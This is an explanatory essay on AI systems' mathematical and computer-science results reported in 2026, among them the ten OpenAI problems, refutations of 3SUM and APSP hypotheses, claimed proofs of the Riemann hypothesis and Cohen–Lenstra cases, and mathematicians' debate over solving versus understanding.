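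Part of the disagreement is about words. A task that succeeds once in a billion attempts is already strictly possible, but at a dollar an attempt, raising the success rate to one in ten reduces the expected cost of a success from a billion dollars to ten. If Yue and colleagues are right, a lot of computing and a good checker could in principle have produced the same successes, but nobody could afford enough computing for anything as long as a research proof.

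Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By the estimates Hutter cites for the human brain, 10^26 operations equal about 300 to 3,000 years of one person's brain activity.

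Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. By this measure, a better algorithm is equivalent to a faster computer, at least for scores the old algorithm could eventually have reached. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because people need it to find better algorithms.

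### Ten problems for $2,000

Around the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. One problem was about how many guests a party needs to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when somebody draws a line in one of k colours between every two guests. With two colours, six guests are enough, and with three, 17 are enough. Mathematicians knew that the number needed grows at least exponentially with k. An early version of OpenAI's model Astra proved that it grows faster than exponentially.

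OpenAI's staff chose the problems and the model produced the arguments. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated them into Lean. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each problem, and complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. According to a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on any of them.

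Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to Fable, a model that was already available. With a generic prompt and no internet access, Fable solved five within 24 hours. This suggests that models could have solved some of the ten for a while, but nobody had asked them to. It doesn't show that Fable could have produced the list, since Alpöge knew in advance that all ten had solutions a model could find. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five.

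Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, was well placed to judge how new the ideas were. One of the ten results concerned a quantum problem on which he had spent a couple of years as a student, and which he had partly solved in 2016. He wrote that the model's proof starts where his paper left off and gets past its limits with techniques that specialists in another field probably know between them. He didn't understand the proof yet, and he expected that even checking all the calculations wouldn't tell him why the approach was a sensible one to try. This is close to what Kac said about magicians, except that the ingredients were familiar to somebody. (A month earlier, Yuen had tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on the same problem, and it didn't get very far.)

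Some results took far more computation. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, for the case where an outside force acts on the liquid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put the cost at $15 million or more, about 7,500 times the cost of the ten problems together. All sides agree that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but they dispute the rest of the credit.

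### An approach nobody had finished trying

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of n places. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps. For years computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce either exponent, and they derived many other results from that assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which shows that the assumption was wrong for both problems. When n is a billion, the new methods save less than 2% of the steps, too little to matter in practice.

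An internal Anthropic model found the proof. Its central step is a faster way to multiply a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer matter. Suppose the first table has N rows and D columns, and the second has D rows and N columns, with D much smaller than N. Each entry of the answer normally takes D multiplications, so computing N²/√D entries one at a time takes about N²√D multiplications. The new method takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than the N² needed to write down the whole answer. It adapts an old algorithm by Don Coppersmith, carrying out only the operations that affect the needed entries.

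Virginia Vassilevska Williams had thought of this approach years earlier. In 2019 she became convinced that a related set of conjectures was false and told her students how to refute them. One of them, Shyan Akmal, tried the idea with several known multiplication methods but not Coppersmith's, and he had not touched his notes since March 2023.

After seeing the model's proof, she gave two public models Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper, and the paper that stated the conjectures. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes. After one more prompt, it found an algorithm in 31 minutes that, together with known results, refutes both the 3SUM and the shortest-paths hypotheses. Opus 5.5 also succeeded, a little more slowly. When she left out the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

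This is about as direct a comparison between an idea and computing time as anyone has made. With the right approach, a fast model solved the problem in less than an hour. However, six failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 40% per attempt, so more attempts might also have found the approach. She also knew by then that Coppersmith's paper was the one to include, and the internal model apparently solved the problem without the notes.

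The human researchers lacked persistence more than insight. They had the idea but tried it in only a few places before moving on. A machine that tried every known multiplication method in turn would eventually have reached Coppersmith's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then did substantial work on the proof, replacing parts that the model had needlessly reinvented, removing the proof's reliance on random choices, strengthening the result and making the proof readable.

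### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version for beginners, in which the number of primes up to n is about as close to its expected value as if each whole number x were prime with independent probability 1/ln(x). The usual version is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip.

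In August, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but produced a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. In October, OpenAI released a proof that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In its paper, OpenAI described its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, in a generalised form.

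Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took no research taste, since it was the most famous problem in mathematics. The new idea in the proof is much harder to identify. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a paper. The Lean version has 17.4 million lines. Reading the proof at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years, so for now people know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas.

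The proof's length is consistent with the machine having found it through an enormous amount of work rather than by finding the right representation. But first proofs are often clumsy, and this one may contain a shorter argument.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Ordinary whole numbers break up into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. If √−5 counts as a number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of class groups. One prediction concerns the imaginary quadratic fields, a family of systems that includes the one with √−5. For any odd prime ℓ, their class groups should contain, on average, exactly 2 elements whose ℓth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1.

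Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, mathematicians couldn't even show that the average was finite. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof that this average is 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the main paper is 191 pages, with a 70-page companion on ℓ = 3. Manjul Bhargava, a Fields medallist, had explained the case of 3 using a cube of numbers, and 新智元 likens the new approach to a pair of such cubes. If that is accurate, the AI system extended a representation that people had already found useful.

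Cogentic, a system of several cooperating agents that runs on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, did the work with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. It is difficult to judge how much his guidance mattered, because a few words from an expert about where to look can save a very long search, as Akmal's notes did.

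### Checking proofs that people already had

Some of the largest projects of 2026 required no new theorems. In September, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher. In October, Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

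In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier and about fifteen colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of one early part of the classification, first proved in a 255-page paper. Axiom's agents covered more than 5,000 times as many pages a day, though Gonthier's team had to build many of its tools first.

This job was close to ideal for copies of an agent working in parallel, because mathematicians had already divided the proof into thousands of separate statements. Agents could work on these at the same time, and Lean could check each one without a person reading it. Few research problems divide so conveniently, and the limits on parallel work would matter more for those that don't.

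### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

One discovery outside mathematics was closer to detective work. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography depend on a few "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent years looking for it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding it.

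In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had taken under half an hour to work out where the curves' seeds came from. Somebody had produced them with an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness in the curves much less plausible. Valsorda reproduced the result.

A seed of this kind is 160 bits long, which allows about 10^48 possibilities, far too many to try. But if a clock that counts in seconds determines the seed, there are only about 32 million possible starting points in a year, and a laptop can test them all. The calculation was easy once somebody had the right hypothesis. People had been searching for a joke that didn't exist, and searching faster would not have helped them, though a faster mind might have given up on the joke sooner. Somebody had also already supplied both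 the question and a perfect way to check the answer.

### The flood

On 12 August, between the ten problems and the results of the autumn, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers considered what the models still lacked. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the ten results extraordinarily impressive, but didn't think models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, their speed would already have produced "much more of a flood of results". (He also warned that readers might find his post out of date within a month.)

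Eight weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

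Further results followed within weeks. At the end of October OpenAI, and then Anthropic, refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve. On 23 November both companies released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, with slightly different bounds. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. The paired proofs resemble Merton's simultaneous discoveries, but companies can choose when to publish, so the timing may owe more to rivalry than to the discovery being inevitable.

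Gowers argued that all-round superiority combined with speed would produce a flood of results, and he took the absence of a flood as evidence that something was missing. The flood that has since come removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that nothing was missing, because speed and a great talent for one part of mathematics, such as proving statements that somebody else has formulated, could also produce a flood. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model got results on about 9% of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts at each problem would have raised that to 62%. More likely, the chance was high for some problems and close to zero for many others.

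Gowers had also noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems solved by August were solved by finding counterexamples. He doubted that this pattern made a good theory, partly because "counterexample" is surprisingly hard to define. The pattern didn't last, since only 21% of the results in the October release were counterexamples.

Some of the October proofs also seem to contain new ideas. One answered the question of whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that none can do this for whole-number solutions, and many hoped to extend that result by finding a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. Nobody found one, and the model's proof doesn't need one.

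Another October paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, told her husband that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces her messages, in which she also called the paper impossible to read without AI help. She still thought there might be a more natural proof. Her reaction suggests that the model did more than recombine familiar parts at high speed, though she had had the paper for only a day.

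People had formulated nearly all of these problems in advance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly says of the November results that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The need for people to supply strategies is less general than the need for them to set the agenda, because many of the October results started from a single prompt. Claude's by-product in August is a partial exception to people setting the agenda, since nobody had asked for it.

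### Solving and understanding

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but held that mathematicians want to understand a problem and that solving it is only a proxy for this. For most of history the proxy worked well, because nobody could prove a hard theorem without learning a great deal on the way. Yuen said that his struggle with the quantum problem had taught him mathematics and shown him that he could solve hard problems, and that he wouldn't trade it for anything.

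The time people need to understand and build on AI results varies a lot. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. By August, other researchers had used the work in at least five papers, one of which disproved another well-known conjecture. So mathematicians can use AI systems' ideas in their own work, at least when the proof is short enough for someone to read.

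Aaronson thinks that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could do all sorts of new things with them. He adds that people willing to leave the understanding and applications to AI could skip that step. If machines can build on their own results, they can prove more theorems without human understanding, though people may still want the theorems because they want to understand the mathematics.

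The computer scientist Mark Braverman goes further than the Fields medallists. He argues that a theorem's importance comes from the value people assign to it, and is not a fact to be discovered, since all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct use. While proofs were scarce, a problem's difficulty was a useful guide to its value. Now that proofs are easy to produce, Braverman wants mathematicians to decide openly which questions are worth asking, and to change their standards without embarrassment. He writes that if somebody invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for cutting the price of gold the same day.

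He says that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", and calls the point categorical. This is reasonable as a claim about who has the right to decide, and no amount of computation would change it. It is much weaker as a claim about ability, because a machine might still suggest questions that mathematicians, once they had seen them, would value more than their own. The releases of 2026 are a poor test of that possibility, because the companies mostly gave their models problems that people already considered important.
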